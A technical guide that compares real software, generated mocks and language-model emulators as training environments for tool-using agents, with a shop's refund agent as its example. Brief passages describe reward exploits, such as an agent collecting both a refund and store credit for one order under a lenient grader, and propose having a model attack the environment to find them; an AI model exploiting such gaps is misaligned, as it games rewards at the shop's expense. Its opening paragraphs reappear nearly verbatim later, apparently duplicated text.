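The abstract gives a tenfold cut in latency, while the main results table gives a little over a twofold one. The tenfold figure is for a single interaction with the app, which took 4.81 seconds live and 0.42 seconds in a copy. The twofold figure is the relevant one for planning a training run, because it is for a complete attempt, which took about 818 seconds live and 365 in a copy. The speedup is smaller for a complete attempt because much of the attempt does not depend on the app. For example, if 500 of the 818 seconds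 went to waiting for the app and the other 318 to work such as running the agent's model, an app 11.5 times as fast would cut the 500 seconds to 43 and the whole attempt to 361.

The paper estimates that one pass over 1,000 tasks, with 12 attempts each, costs over $28,000 more on the live apps. Nearly all of that is rent for phones in a data centre, at $0.17 a minute: 12,000 attempts of 13.6 minutes come to about $27,800. The model grader adds only $60. A developer whose agent calls an API needs no rented phones, so the refund agent's shop would save far less by replacing the payment company's test mode with a mock.

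A missing refund rule or an invented tracking reply matters only if it makes the agent worse after training. To measure that, researchers train copies of one model on the same tasks with different kinds of tools, then test every copy on unseen tasks. Only some of these experiments test the agents on live services.

### An emulator against real office software

Li and colleagues, who built Simia, compared an emulator with real software on OfficeBench, the test of office work across several applications. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate larger models' attempts. They then trained it with 64 steps of GRPO on tasks that need one application, in two separate runs. The benchmark's own software answered the tool calls in one run, and o4-mini answered them in the other. The test tasks need two or three applications.

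| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then GRPO with the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then GRPO with the emulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues don't give the number of test tasks, but nearly all their scores match whole numbers of tasks solved out of 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks. If those totals are right, the agent trained on the emulator solved 33 of the two-application tasks and the other agent 31. On the three-application tasks it solved 19, about three more than the other agent. With 51 tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about seven percentage points, or three to four tasks. The results are therefore decent evidence that the emulator did no great harm, but only weak evidence that it was better. The agent trained on the emulator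 also led on the three-application tasks throughout training, but successive measurements of one training run share much of the same random error.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to more informative error messages, but their only evidence is the example of the overlapping lunch break. They could have tested this directly by adding similar explanations to the real software's failure messages and training a third copy of the model. The scores do ease the worry that an agent trained on a helpful emulator will struggle when error messages are less informative. OfficeBench's own failure messages are short and fixed, and the agent that had practised with long explanations still did at least as well there as the one trained on the real software.

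Two features of the design make the result harder to apply elsewhere. For OfficeBench, the emulator's prompt included the task's data, although the paper's abstract describes simulation without access to such data. The shop could supply this data for its own orders but not for a small carrier. The model that emulated the tools also scored the emulated attempts, and Li and colleagues don't explain what scored the attempts in the real software. If the scoring methods differed, that may explain some of the gap.

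They also compared two sources of data for training by imitation alone, recorded attempts and attempts written entirely by a model, including the tool replies. With equal numbers of each, the trained models scored about the same on OfficeBench and on AgentBench, a set of tests that includes web browsing and shopping. On τ²-bench, models trained on 5,000 written attempts did better than those trained on 5,000 recorded ones.

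### Generated copies against live apps

*GUI-GENESIS* comes closer to a real deployment. It describes training agents to operate mini-apps inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The agents all started from the same 32-billion-parameter model, which had learned from fixed screenshots. One practised in the live apps, where a vision model judged whether each attempt succeeded. Two others practised in generated copies of the apps, one graded by a vision model and the other by code that inspects the app's internal records. All of them then attempted 149 new tasks in the live apps, and people judged the results.

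| Training | Live apps, judged by people | Generated copies, model grader | Generated copies, code grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.9% (55 tasks) | 63.8% | 38.9% |
| Live apps, model grader | 40.9% (61) | 63.8% | 44.3% |
| Generated copies, model grader | 41.6% (62) | 69.8% | 47.7% |
| Generated copies, code grader | 42.3% (63) | 71.8% | 49.0% |

The abstract reports that training on the generated copies beat training on the live apps by 3.27%, a relative figure that amounts to two tasks out of 149. A score of 42% on 149 tasks has a standard error of about four percentage points, or six tasks, so this test can't reliably rank the three trained agents. Even the eight-task gain over the starting model is uncertain. The experiment does support the more modest claim that training on the copies worked about as well as training on the live apps, which is still useful because the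 copies were far cheaper to run.

The design also separates the effects of the environment and the grader, which most of the other experiments mix. Keeping the model grader but moving from live apps to copies gained one task, and then replacing the model grader with code gained one more. The team could not build the combination of live apps and a code grader because it had no access to the apps' internal records.

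The abstract gives a tenfold cut in latency, while the main results give a little over a twofold one. The larger figure is for a single interaction with the app, which took 4.81 seconds live and 0.42 seconds in a copy. The smaller figure, which is the relevant one for planning a training run, is for a complete attempt, which took about 818 seconds live and 365 in a copy. The gain is smaller because much of an attempt does not depend on the app's speed. For example, if 500 of the 818 seconds were spent waiting for the app and the other 318 on work such as running the agent's model, an app 11.5 times as fast would cut the wait to 43 seconds and the whole attempt to 361.

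The team estimates that one pass over 1,000 tasks, with 12 attempts each, costs over $28,000 more on the live apps. Nearly all of that is rent for phones in a data centre. At $0.17 a minute, 12,000 attempts of 13.6 minutes come to about $27,800. The model grader adds $60. An agent that calls an API needs no rented phones, so the shop would save far less by replacing the payment company's test mode with a mock.

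### Generated mocks against an emulator

Wang and colleagues compared mocks and emulation directly. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 3,315 tasks in 526 of the mock services generated by their AWM pipeline. They also trained the same models on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 answering the calls instead of the generated code. They tested the agents on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, and MCP-Universe, whose tasks use real online services for maps, finance and web search. Each cell gives the result for the agent trained with the emulator first, then for the agent trained on mocks.

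| Model size | Function calling | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 55.5 / 64.5 | 13.7 / 22.6 | 6.2 / 6.7 |
| 8 billion | 52.5 / 65.9 | 31.3 / 33.5 | 6.2 / 11.2 |
| 14 billion | 67.7 / 70.2 | 31.4 / 39.0 | 10.6 / 12.3 |

Agents trained on mocks scored higher in all nine overall comparisons, though sometimes by very little. The MCP-Universe percentages are consistent with a test of 179 tasks, which would put the agents trained on mocks ahead by one, nine and three tasks. The nine-task lead comes from financial analysis, where the agent trained on mocks solved 14 of 40 tasks and the other agent solved four.

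The emulator had some wins that don't show in the overall scores. The three tests have 12 categories in total, which gives 36 comparisons across the three model sizes. The mocks were ahead in 24, the emulator was ahead in eight, and four were tied. Most of the emulator's wins were small. In one, its agent solved two of 50 web-search tasks and the mocks' agent solved none. The clearest win was in telecom customer service with the middle-sized model, where the emulator's agent succeeded 29.2% of the time and the mocks' agent 23.5%. At two sizes, the emulator's agents also did better on questions that test whether a model invents tool calls. Wang and colleagues think the mocks' agents did worse there because the mocks' reward for well-formed calls discourages an agent from declining to use a tool.

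Training on model-emulated tools sometimes made the model worse. On τ²-bench, the largest model's score fell from 36.7% to 31.4% overall and from 65.4% to 48.9% on the retail tasks. When the same model trained on the mocks, its retail score fell by less than two points.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models trained on EnvScaler's 191 generated services. EnvScaler's middle-sized model scored 39.4% on τ²-bench, above AWM's 33.5%, though Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's tasks may overlap with the benchmark. The EnvScaler model's function-calling score fell from 53.8 before training to 36.8, while AWM's model scored 65.9. That 29-point gap between two sets of mocks is more than twice the largest gap between AWM's mocks and the emulator, so knowing that an environment is a mock gives little idea of how good an agent it will produce.

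### How much of the gap comes from the grader

The AWM comparison changes the grading as well as the source of the tool replies. AWM's grader combines GPT-5's judgement with code that inspects the database. An emulator has no database to inspect, so presumably a model scored the emulated attempts from their text alone.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on the mocks using GPT-5 alone, the checking code alone, or both as the grader. The table shows the average score of the three model sizes on each test, along with results for emulated training and the untrained models.

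| Training | Function calling | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| Emulator | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Mocks, model grader | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Mocks, code grader | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Mocks, both graders | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

With a model as the only grader, the mocks did no better than the emulator on two of the three tests and led by about three tasks out of 179 on MCP-Universe. In the nine comparisons behind these averages, the mocks and the emulator each won four and tied one. If a model alone scored the emulated attempts, the grader explains most of the reported gap. The mocks still have a real advantage, because the better grader needs a database to inspect, but it would come more from the records a mock keeps than from the replies it gives.

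Neither grader helped much alone, and on τ²-bench each left the models slightly worse than no training did. Wang and colleagues explain that the model grader has no evidence of what changed in the data, while the code grader can fail honest attempts when the mock is faulty. Partial credit may also help. The code grader gives only 1 or 0, but the combined grader gives 0.1 for a partly completed task, so a group of attempts with no full success can still produce an update.

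In the main AWM runs, the agent learned to act on only its most recent turns, as it would during the tests. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the smallest model on the full history, it scored 55.4 on function calling and 15.9 on τ²-bench, close to the 55.5 and 13.7 reached with the emulator. Other training choices can therefore create or remove a gap as large as the one between the two kinds of tool.

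The combined grader is not perfectly repeatable either. Wang and colleagues had three models each judge 100 attempts five times. The five verdicts differed for 9.2% of attempts with GPT-5.1, 18.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% with the open model Qwen3.5. AWM trains with 16 attempts per group, so at the 9.2% rate, about 79% of groups would contain at least one attempt whose reward depends partly on luck, if such attempts are spread randomly across groups. A unanimous verdict can also be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake five times. The combined grader is cheap, at about $1.80 for a training step of up to 1,024 attempts.

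In *GUI-GENESIS*, the vision model passed 71.8% of the best agent's attempts in the generated copies, while the code passed 49.0%, a difference of 34 tasks out of 149. In one case, the vision model missed that the agent had booked a ride with the wrong intermediate stops. It also gave the starting model and the agent trained on live apps the same score, 63.8%, which would suggest that live training had no effect. Both the code and the people who judged the live tests rated the trained agent higher.

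Yet the agent trained with the lenient grader solved only one fewer live task than the agent trained with the code. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so an agent can still learn from a grader that passes too many attempts, if the grader passes good ones more often than bad ones. The AWM results suggest a much larger effect, and the WeChat test is too small to contradict them.

### Real text or invented text

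*ZeroSearch* (2025) found that search agents trained on results written by a language model did about as well as agents trained on real search results. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) builds its environment without a language model. A program generates a society of people linked by family and friendship, fills in a template article about each person, and writes questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" A logic program works out the answers, so no judge is needed to assign the reward.

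Researchers trained four models, the largest with seven billion parameters, on about 55,000 questions set in invented worlds. For comparison, they trained the same models on 55,000 questions about real Wikipedia articles, using the same search program and training method. After training in the invented worlds, Qwen2.5-7B's score for matching the correct answer rose from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions concern real articles. On FRAMES, whose questions can need up to 15 steps, it rose from 16.2 to 35.4.

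Training on real text gave better results on tests built from the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia as the training questions. On tests from newer editions, its advantage shrank for all four models and disappeared for the two Qwen models. Kabra and colleagues argue that a model can answer some questions about real articles from memory, and so learns less about searching. Their main evidence comes from SynthWorlds, which pairs questions about real facts with matching questions about invented ones. Training on real text maintained or widened the gap between scores on the two kinds of question, while Kabra and colleagues report that training in invented worlds closed it.

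Their detailed scores support this only for the Qwen models. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 23.6 to 39.1 on the real half and from 15.6 to 40.6 on the invented half. Llama-3.2-3B still scored about four points lower on the invented half after training, and for Phi-4-mini the gap grew from 7.0 to 8.4 points.

This experiment separates invented data from invented behaviour, because both groups of agents used the same working search program and only the articles differed. The refund agent's equivalent would be a payment service with correct rules and made-up customers, and the results give some reason to think that made-up customers would do little harm. Carelessly designed data can still do damage, though. When Kabra and colleagues used questions that describe a person by rare attributes, the agents learned to copy the description into a single search and stopped breaking questions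 into steps. A refund agent could learn a similar shortcut if the complaints it trained on always quoted the order number.

### Repairing mocks, and emulating only the changes

Generated mocks contain many bugs, and repairing them is worthwhile only if it improves the agent. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, using 500 generated websites for shopping, banking and four other fields. Only 48.6% of the tasks on the raw sites could be completed. Programs and language models then found and repaired faults until 94.8% could be, taking an average of 18 minutes per site. The team trained a very small network, with fewer than ten million parameters, to choose the next action on a page. The training results are averages over three runs.

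| Training | WebArena subset (180 tasks) | WebShop (500) | MiniWoB++ (560) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for success | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for partial progress too | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Repair helped on all three outside tests, and rewarding progress that code could confirm added a gain of about the same size. To find out which faults matter, Zhang and colleagues put them back into repaired sites one type at a time. The most common faults, such as placeholder text or an implausible price, did only modest harm. Rarer faults that made a task impossible, such as a missing submit button, lowered the success rate the most. The agent fails such a task whatever it does, so training penalises correct actions.

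The sites themselves mix code with emulation. Ordinary actions such as following a link or typing into a field run as fixed code. When the agent does something that should change the stored data, such as placing an order, a language model proposes the change, and the system accepts it only if it touches permitted fields and breaks none of the site's rules. Zhang and colleagues compared this design with three alternatives:

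| Simulator | Agreement with the reference data | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers every step | 97.1% | 22,400 |
| Model proposes changes, code checks them | 96.3% | 3,900 |
| Model makes changes, no check | 88.2% | 3,600 |
| Fixed code, stored data never changes | 71.5% | Almost none |

Emulating every step produced 210 attempts per hour, so the refund agent's 128,000 attempts would take about 610 hours. Emulating only the checked changes produced 1,820 per hour, which would reduce the time to about 70 hours. The check uses 300 tokens per attempt and prevents most of the errors. Training without it lowered success on new generated sites from 58.7% to 48.1%.

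The agreement scores are not comparable with the emulators' much lower results in EnvSimBench. A simulator that never records a change scored 71.5% on agreement, probably because most steps on a website change nothing. The reference data also describes how the generated site should behave. Zhang and colleagues did not train an agent on real websites for comparison.

### How far to trust the results

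In nearly all these experiments, the researchers' own option won. Li and colleagues proposed training with emulators, and theirs beat real software, while the mocks that Wang and colleagues proposed generating beat an emulator. Kabra and colleagues are a partial exception, since they report the tests on which real text won. Researchers naturally put more work into their own system than into the one they compare it with, and emulators vary widely in quality. At Apple, an emulator with access to earlier calls trained much better agents than one without it, so a mock that beats one emulator might lose to another.

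The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports training a much larger one, GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion. The paper comes from Surge AI, which built the environment, a simulation of the customer-support department of an invented computer-parts shop, with over 2,500 records and 23 tools. After one pass through 1,000 training tasks, the model's pass rate on new tasks in the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and it also improved on the retail part of τ²-bench. This suggests that a careful mock can still teach a large model. But the team trained it in only one environment, so the result doesn't show whether an emulator or a cheaper mock would have done as well.

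Most of the tests are too small to reliably detect the differences they report. A test needs roughly 1,500 independent tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two agents that succeed about 40% of the time. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces that number somewhat, but the WeChat test has only 149 tasks and the OfficeBench tests seem to have about 50 each. Only the WeChat test and MCP-Universe involve live services. The others use self-hosted software or frozen text, so they can't test whether an agent copes with a service that has changed since training.

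Average success rates can also miss the failures that would worry the shop most. Suppose 2% of its test tasks involve a customer whose charge the shop has already refunded, and an agent trained on a carelessly built mock refunds all of them again. The agent's overall score would fall by at most two percentage points, which is less than the random error in the WeChat and OfficeBench tests.

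## Combining the three and choosing for each tool

The shop can put most of its effort into the payment tool and accept rougher replies from the carrier tool, as long as both tools work in the same attempt. Several AI developers have published mixed designs. Some use a different source of replies for each tool, and others change the source between stages of training.

### A different source for each tool

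The simplest way to combine them is to run the software the developer controls and imitate the rest. The order system, its database and any command line the agent needs run in a container, while mocks replace outside services such as the payment company. CUA-Gym uses a similar mixture of real desktop programs and mock web applications across its tasks.

Nanbeige LLM Lab, part of the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, uses all three kinds of tool. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes how the lab produced training examples for a three-billion-parameter model. The lab collected thousands of MCP tool descriptions and grouped tools that work well together. For each group, an agent with web search gathered real data, stored it in a local database and rewrote the tools in Python.

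The lab made two exceptions. It kept live services for web search, web scraping and access to code repositories, because a fixed database can't reproduce results that change from day to day. It used a language model to emulate the replies of tools that need a lot of supporting software and are hard to rebuild in Python.

The model was trained to imitate these attempts, so it did little harm if a search returned different pages the next day. A developer reusing the lab's design for reinforcement learning should first record the search results, then replay them so that every attempt gets the same pages.

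*ParaAgent* combines saved real replies with an emulator. A program first rejects any call that names an unknown tool, leaves out a required argument or breaks the tool's format. If the system has a saved reply for a valid call, it can return that. Otherwise a language model writes a reply, and the system saves it for next time. The model learned from 241,949 real pairs of requests and replies. That averages fewer than five pairs for each of the 50,011 tools in the library, which is enough to show what a normal reply looks like but probably not how the tool fails.

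### A different source for each stage

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used simulated tools mainly in the first stage of agent training. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the model learns to imitate successful attempts in that stage, before it moves on to reinforcement learning.

For the imitation stage, the researchers collected more than 3,000 real MCP tools and generated over 20,000 invented ones. They then created thousands of agents with different instructions and tools, and wrote tasks with explicit criteria for success. A language model played the user, and a simulator answered the tool calls. The simulator kept track of state between calls and sometimes returned a partial failure on purpose. Another model judged the attempts, and only those that met the criteria went into the training data. Because simulated tools don't behave exactly like real ones, the researchers added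 real sandboxes for work such as coding, where a project's own tests can check the result.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the software engineering tasks came from real changes to GitHub projects and ran in real sandboxes, with more than 10,000 available at once.

This order suits emulated replies because the developer can discard a bad attempt before the model learns from it. Nanbeige LLM Lab also filters individual steps. If a successful attempt contains a wrong tool call, the lab keeps the call in the text so the model sees how the agent recovered, but doesn't train the model to make that call. GRPO offers less protection because one undetected bad reply affects the whole group.

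A model can learn a lot about using tools from emulated examples alone. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes 161,608 simulated training samples and reports a score of 60 on τ²-bench after training on simulated data without dedicated reinforcement learning. Kimi K2 scored 66.1 after both training on simulated data and reinforcement learning. The models differ in size and much else, so the six-point gap doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

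In *Kimi Researcher*, Moonshot AI gives another reason to go on to reinforcement learning. It argues that imitation data is tied to particular tool versions, so models trained on it generalise poorly when the tools change. If the shop's agent had only imitated attempts made with last year's carriers, a renamed status might confuse it.

*CM2* (2026) also uses emulated tools for reinforcement learning. A language model answers the tool calls because keeping real APIs running takes too much engineering work. The reward comes from a checklist, which is sensible when there is no database to inspect.

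Several developers instead generate programs for this stage. Wang and colleagues, who built AWM, report that DeepSeek created thousands of executable environments for DeepSeek-V3.2 but did not release them or the pipeline that made them.

*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, builds environments from real material, including MCP server descriptions, the documentation of existing tools, and companies' product requirement documents. For each topic, one agent searches the web for real data and builds a database, which it expands over several rounds. A coding agent writes the tools and a set of tests for each. The result is 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, or about ten per environment.

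The pipeline keeps a tool if it compiles and passes more than half of its tests. It would therefore keep a refund tool that passed eight tests out of ten, even if the two failures were the only tests of whether it rejects a second refund. The threshold may be reasonable for a weather tool, but the shop should require its payment mock to pass every test.

In the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), Kuaishou reports running tens of thousands of sandboxes at once for its coding model. For Moonshot's later model Kimi K3, the newsletter writer codepointer puts the number at 51 million in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. This is presumably the total for all of its agent training, so it isn't comparable with Kimi K2's 10,000 at once. One of DeepSeek's units serves about that many sandboxes in 17 typical days. The trade magazine Open Source For You reports that AgentENV, the software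 that runs Kimi K3's sandboxes, gives each one its own kernel, network and file system.

Training in real coding sandboxes may also help with other tools. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that gains from reinforcement learning across about 120,000 coding environments carried over to other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. If this holds for other models, the shop could start from a model with these general skills and use its own environment to teach its refund rules.

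Companies usually describe the mixture they settled on and say less about the ones they abandoned. Their reports are good evidence that a mixture can work at scale but weak evidence that it is the best one.

### When tools keep different records

An environment can be wrong even if each of its tools behaves correctly. Suppose the order system runs in a container with its own database, and the payment mock stores refunds separately. The agent refunds $80, then looks up the order to confirm. The order system has no record of the refund, so it still shows the order as paid in full. The agent may try again or tell the customer that the refund failed. A grader that reads only the order system would also miss the refund and fail a correct attempt.

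Separate records can also create exploits. Suppose the order system can issue store credit, but should refuse if the shop has already refunded the order. If the order system has no record of refunds, the agent can refund $80 to the customer's card and then give her another $80 in credit. A grader that scores the simulated customer's satisfaction will reward the mistake.

Emulators make such gaps more likely. *ToolVerse* (2026), which describes a system that turns tool definitions into working programs, lists poor handling of lasting changes as one weakness of emulated environments. Apple's emulator, for example, receives only the earlier calls to the same application.

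Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that outdated replies harm training. They trained models on data from the system in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, which stores one reply for each call and returns it even after the agent has changed something. After this training, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on AppWorld's normal test set fell from 33.2% to 11.5%. They suggest the stored replies as a possible cause, but this is probably not the whole explanation. The same model's score rose to 62.4% after it trained on data from an Apple emulator that had no access to earlier calls and could give contradictory replies just as easily. The two data sets also contain different tasks.

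The remedy is to keep all the facts of a task in one database and have every tool use it. *Agent-World* defines an environment as a database and a set of tools that read it and may write to it. AWM gives each service a single database. In SynthAPI, the generator described in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro writes each application, and the tools read or change objects in that application's database. A mixed environment extends this design to tools of different kinds.

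For the refund agent, the payment mock's tables can sit on the same database server as the order system's, so one snapshot saves both and one reset restores them. The order software doesn't need access to the payment tables, and the agent's account shouldn't have direct access to any of them.

In real life, the payment company and the shop keep separate records, and the order system typically updates an order when the payment company sends notice of an issued refund. The mock should send the same notification, so that the real order software processes it as it would after release. If notifications usually take a few seconds, the mock can delay them by a fixed amount of simulated time. The agent can then learn to check the payment record before concluding that a refund has failed.

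An emulated tool needs a small program between it and the database. When the agent tracks a parcel, the program reads the parcel's row and puts it in the emulator's prompt, and the emulator only writes the reply. When the agent files a claim, the program checks the rules and adds the row, and the emulator writes the confirmation. This avoids a problem seen in EnvSimBench, where emulators often returned a correct reply but recorded the wrong changes. The current rows can also replace the history of earlier calls in the prompt, so it no longer grows with every call.

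The developer can test the connections between tools with rules that should always hold. For example, once any notification has arrived, an order's refunded amount in the order system should equal the sum of the refunds on its charge. A script can check this after each call.

*Agent-World*'s method of writing tasks suggests another test. The method links two tools when one needs the other's output, such as creating an order and looking up its details, and follows these links to produce sequences of calls. The shop can link tools wherever one writes a record that another reads, then run each pair in order, for example refunding a charge and then looking up the order, or filing a claim and then listing the claims. An environment with 15 tools has at most 210 ordered pairs, so a script can test all of them.

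Services that run outside the developer's machines can't share the database. This matters little for web search, which doesn't change any data. It matters more if the shop uses the payment company's test mode, because refunds are then recorded on that company's servers. The grader would have to look them up there, and the order system would have to receive payment notifications from outside the sandbox.

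### Five questions for each tool

A developer can choose each tool's source by answering five questions in order.

1. *Does the reward depend on state that the tool holds?* If the grader has to know whether a refund exists, a program should store that refund. This means using the real software or a mock. If the grader only needs to know what the agent did with a reply, an emulator is still possible.
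2. *Can the developer run and reset the software locally?* If so, the real software is usually the best choice. Sandboxes are cheap compared with GPUs, and the developer doesn't have to discover and copy the software's rules. If the developer can't run the software and the reward depends on its state, the tool should be a mock.
3. *How many calls will the agent make, and to how many distinct services?* Many calls to one service favour a mock. A few calls to each of many services favour an emulator, unless a person can learn each service's rules and check the code quickly.
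4. *What would a wrong reply teach?* The developer should write down the worst plausible error and the habit that training would reinforce. If the habit would cost money after release, the rule in question belongs in code, even if an emulator handles the rest of the tool. For parcel tracking, a wrong depot is harmless, but a misread "label created" status is not.
5. *Who could be harmed by a real call?* This question matters if the developer is still considering a live service. Public look-ups without personal data may be acceptable if the provider allows them. A call that moves money, sends a message or uses a real customer's details should never reach a live service during training.

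The answer to the second question can override a preference for emulation. An emulator may suit a tool that only looks things up, but if the shop already has the software, running that software is safer. The answer to the fourth question often means splitting a tool in two, as with the carriers.

### The refund agent's environment

The table applies the first four questions to the refund agent.

| Tool | Reward depends on its state? | Runs locally? | Use | Worst lesson | Choice |
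|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order system | Yes | Yes | Many calls, one service | Trusting an outdated order status | Real software in a container |
| Payment service | Yes | No | Many calls, one service | Refunding a charge twice | Mock |
| Parcel tracking | No | No | Few calls to each of 200 carriers | Refusing a refund that the shop owes | Emulator with parcel facts from the database |
| Carrier claims | Yes | No | Few calls to each of 200 carriers | Filing the same claim twice | One mock for all carriers, with emulated wording |

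The answer to the fifth question also supports these choices, since none of them uses a live service. Even a practice claim filed with a real carrier could send an employee looking for a parcel that doesn't exist.

The claims mock can be one program instead of 200, with a table row for each carrier giving its claims deadline, its maximum compensation and whether it requires proof of purchase. Where the shop doesn't know a small carrier's rules, the setup script can generate plausible ones from a seed and put them in a policy document that the agent can read. The agent then has to look up the rules instead of memorising them.

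Suppose the customer who placed order 4417 reports that her parcel is missing and asks for her $80 back. The parcel is at the Leeds depot because the label lacks a flat number. A good attempt would use the environment like this:

1. The agent looks up the order. The real order system returns the tracking number and an address without a flat number.
2. The agent tracks the parcel. The program finds the parcel's row, and the emulator reports that the carrier is holding the parcel at the depot.
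3. The agent asks the customer for her full address, and she gives the flat number. A language model plays the customer, with the flat number in its instructions.
4. The agent corrects the address in the order system and asks the carrier to redeliver. The claims mock checks that the new address is complete, records the request and updates the parcel's row.
5. The agent tracks the parcel again to confirm. The row has changed, so the emulator reports that the carrier has scheduled a new delivery.

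The grader then reads the database once. It should find a complete address, one redelivery request and no refund. It also has to confirm that the agent told the customer what would happen next.

The shop can prepare most of the tracking replies before training. If four of the 20 calls in each attempt go to a carrier, the run makes 512,000 carrier calls, and generating a new reply for each would cost about $4,600 at the larger emulator's price of about 0.9 cents per call. But the 2,000 tasks involve only a few parcels each. With two parcels per task, the shop needs 4,000 starting replies, which cost about $36, and it can read a sample of them before training starts.

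During training, the system would store each reply with the call and database rows that the emulator received, and reuse it whenever the same call and rows come up again. Once the agent has arranged a redelivery, the rows differ, so the system can't return the old reply by mistake. This requires the emulator to work from the call and rows alone, without the agent's messages.

### A pilot before the full run

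The pilot starts by comparing sample replies with those of the real service. The shop can send the same 200 short sequences of calls to the payment mock and to the payment company's test mode. The sequences should cover every row of the refund table, including repeated and excessive refunds. The most serious difference is a call that succeeds in one and fails in the other. Missing or extra fields come next, and differences in wording matter least. For the tracking tool, the shop can use replies it has saved for past parcels, with the customers' details replaced.

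Next, a strong model should attack the environment as it would a single tool, and also look for ways to use one tool to undo or duplicate what another has done. For example, it could try to get both a refund and store credit for one order, or claim compensation for a parcel the customer has received.

The third step is a short training run of 200 tasks with 64 attempts at each. That makes 12,800 attempts, a tenth of the full run, and costs about $3,000 at 24 cents per attempt. AWM's grader separates errors in the environment from errors by the agent, and from completed and partly completed tasks. The shop should also record environment errors separately, with the name of the tool that failed. If one tool causes most of the lost attempts, the developer knows to repair it first.

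The last step is to test the agent on real tasks that it didn't train on, and the test has to use different tools too. In *PhGPO* (2026), a language model produces the tool replies in both training and evaluation. This makes the experiment controlled and repeatable, but a higher score could partly come from the agent adapting to the emulator. Nanbeige LLM Lab holds out a small set of test tasks, which helps it compare versions quickly. However, those tasks use the same kinds of mixed environment as its training data, so they can't replace a test on real services.

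The refund agent can take its final test with the real order software, the payment company's test mode and saved tracking replies from real parcels. The shop should give the untrained model the same tasks to measure the improvement. It should also include at least 300 cases in which the charge has already been refunded, because an ordinary sample would contain few of them. If the agent makes no duplicate refunds in 300 such cases, its true rate of duplicate refunds in these cases is probably below 1%. The payment calls for them take less than two minutes at 30 calls per second.

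Some results should make the developer change the design:

| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| After several rounds of repair, the payment mock still accepts calls that the test mode rejects | Finish training in the test mode, if the vendor allows it |
| The emulator contradicts the parcel facts in its prompt | Fill in fixed reply templates from the database instead |
| An agent trained on one carrier's wording does as well with unfamiliar carriers as one trained on 200 | Drop the emulator and write one simple tracking mock |
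| Copies of the order system cause many faults or long waits | Mock the few order operations that the agent uses |
| Training reward rises but the score on real tasks doesn't | Find the tool responsible before training further |

The first change is practical. If the last tenth of the full run used the test mode, its 12,800 attempts would make about 128,000 payment calls, which take a little over an hour at 30 calls per second. Creating a charge for each attempt would add about seven minutes. If the whole run used the test mode, the payment calls alone would take almost 12 hours, even if they arrived at a steady rate.

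To find the tool responsible for a gap between training and real tasks, the developer can replace one tool at a time. The trained agent attempts a set of test tasks in the training environment, then repeats them with the test mode in place of the payment mock, and again with saved real tracking replies in place of the emulated ones. Suppose the agent solves 60% in the training environment, 58% with the real payment rules and 41% with the real tracking replies. The payment mock is then probably good enough, and the shop should work on the emulator. If neither replacement lowers the score much, the cause may lie in the customer's messages, the grader or the choice of tasks, in which case a more faithful tool wouldn't help.
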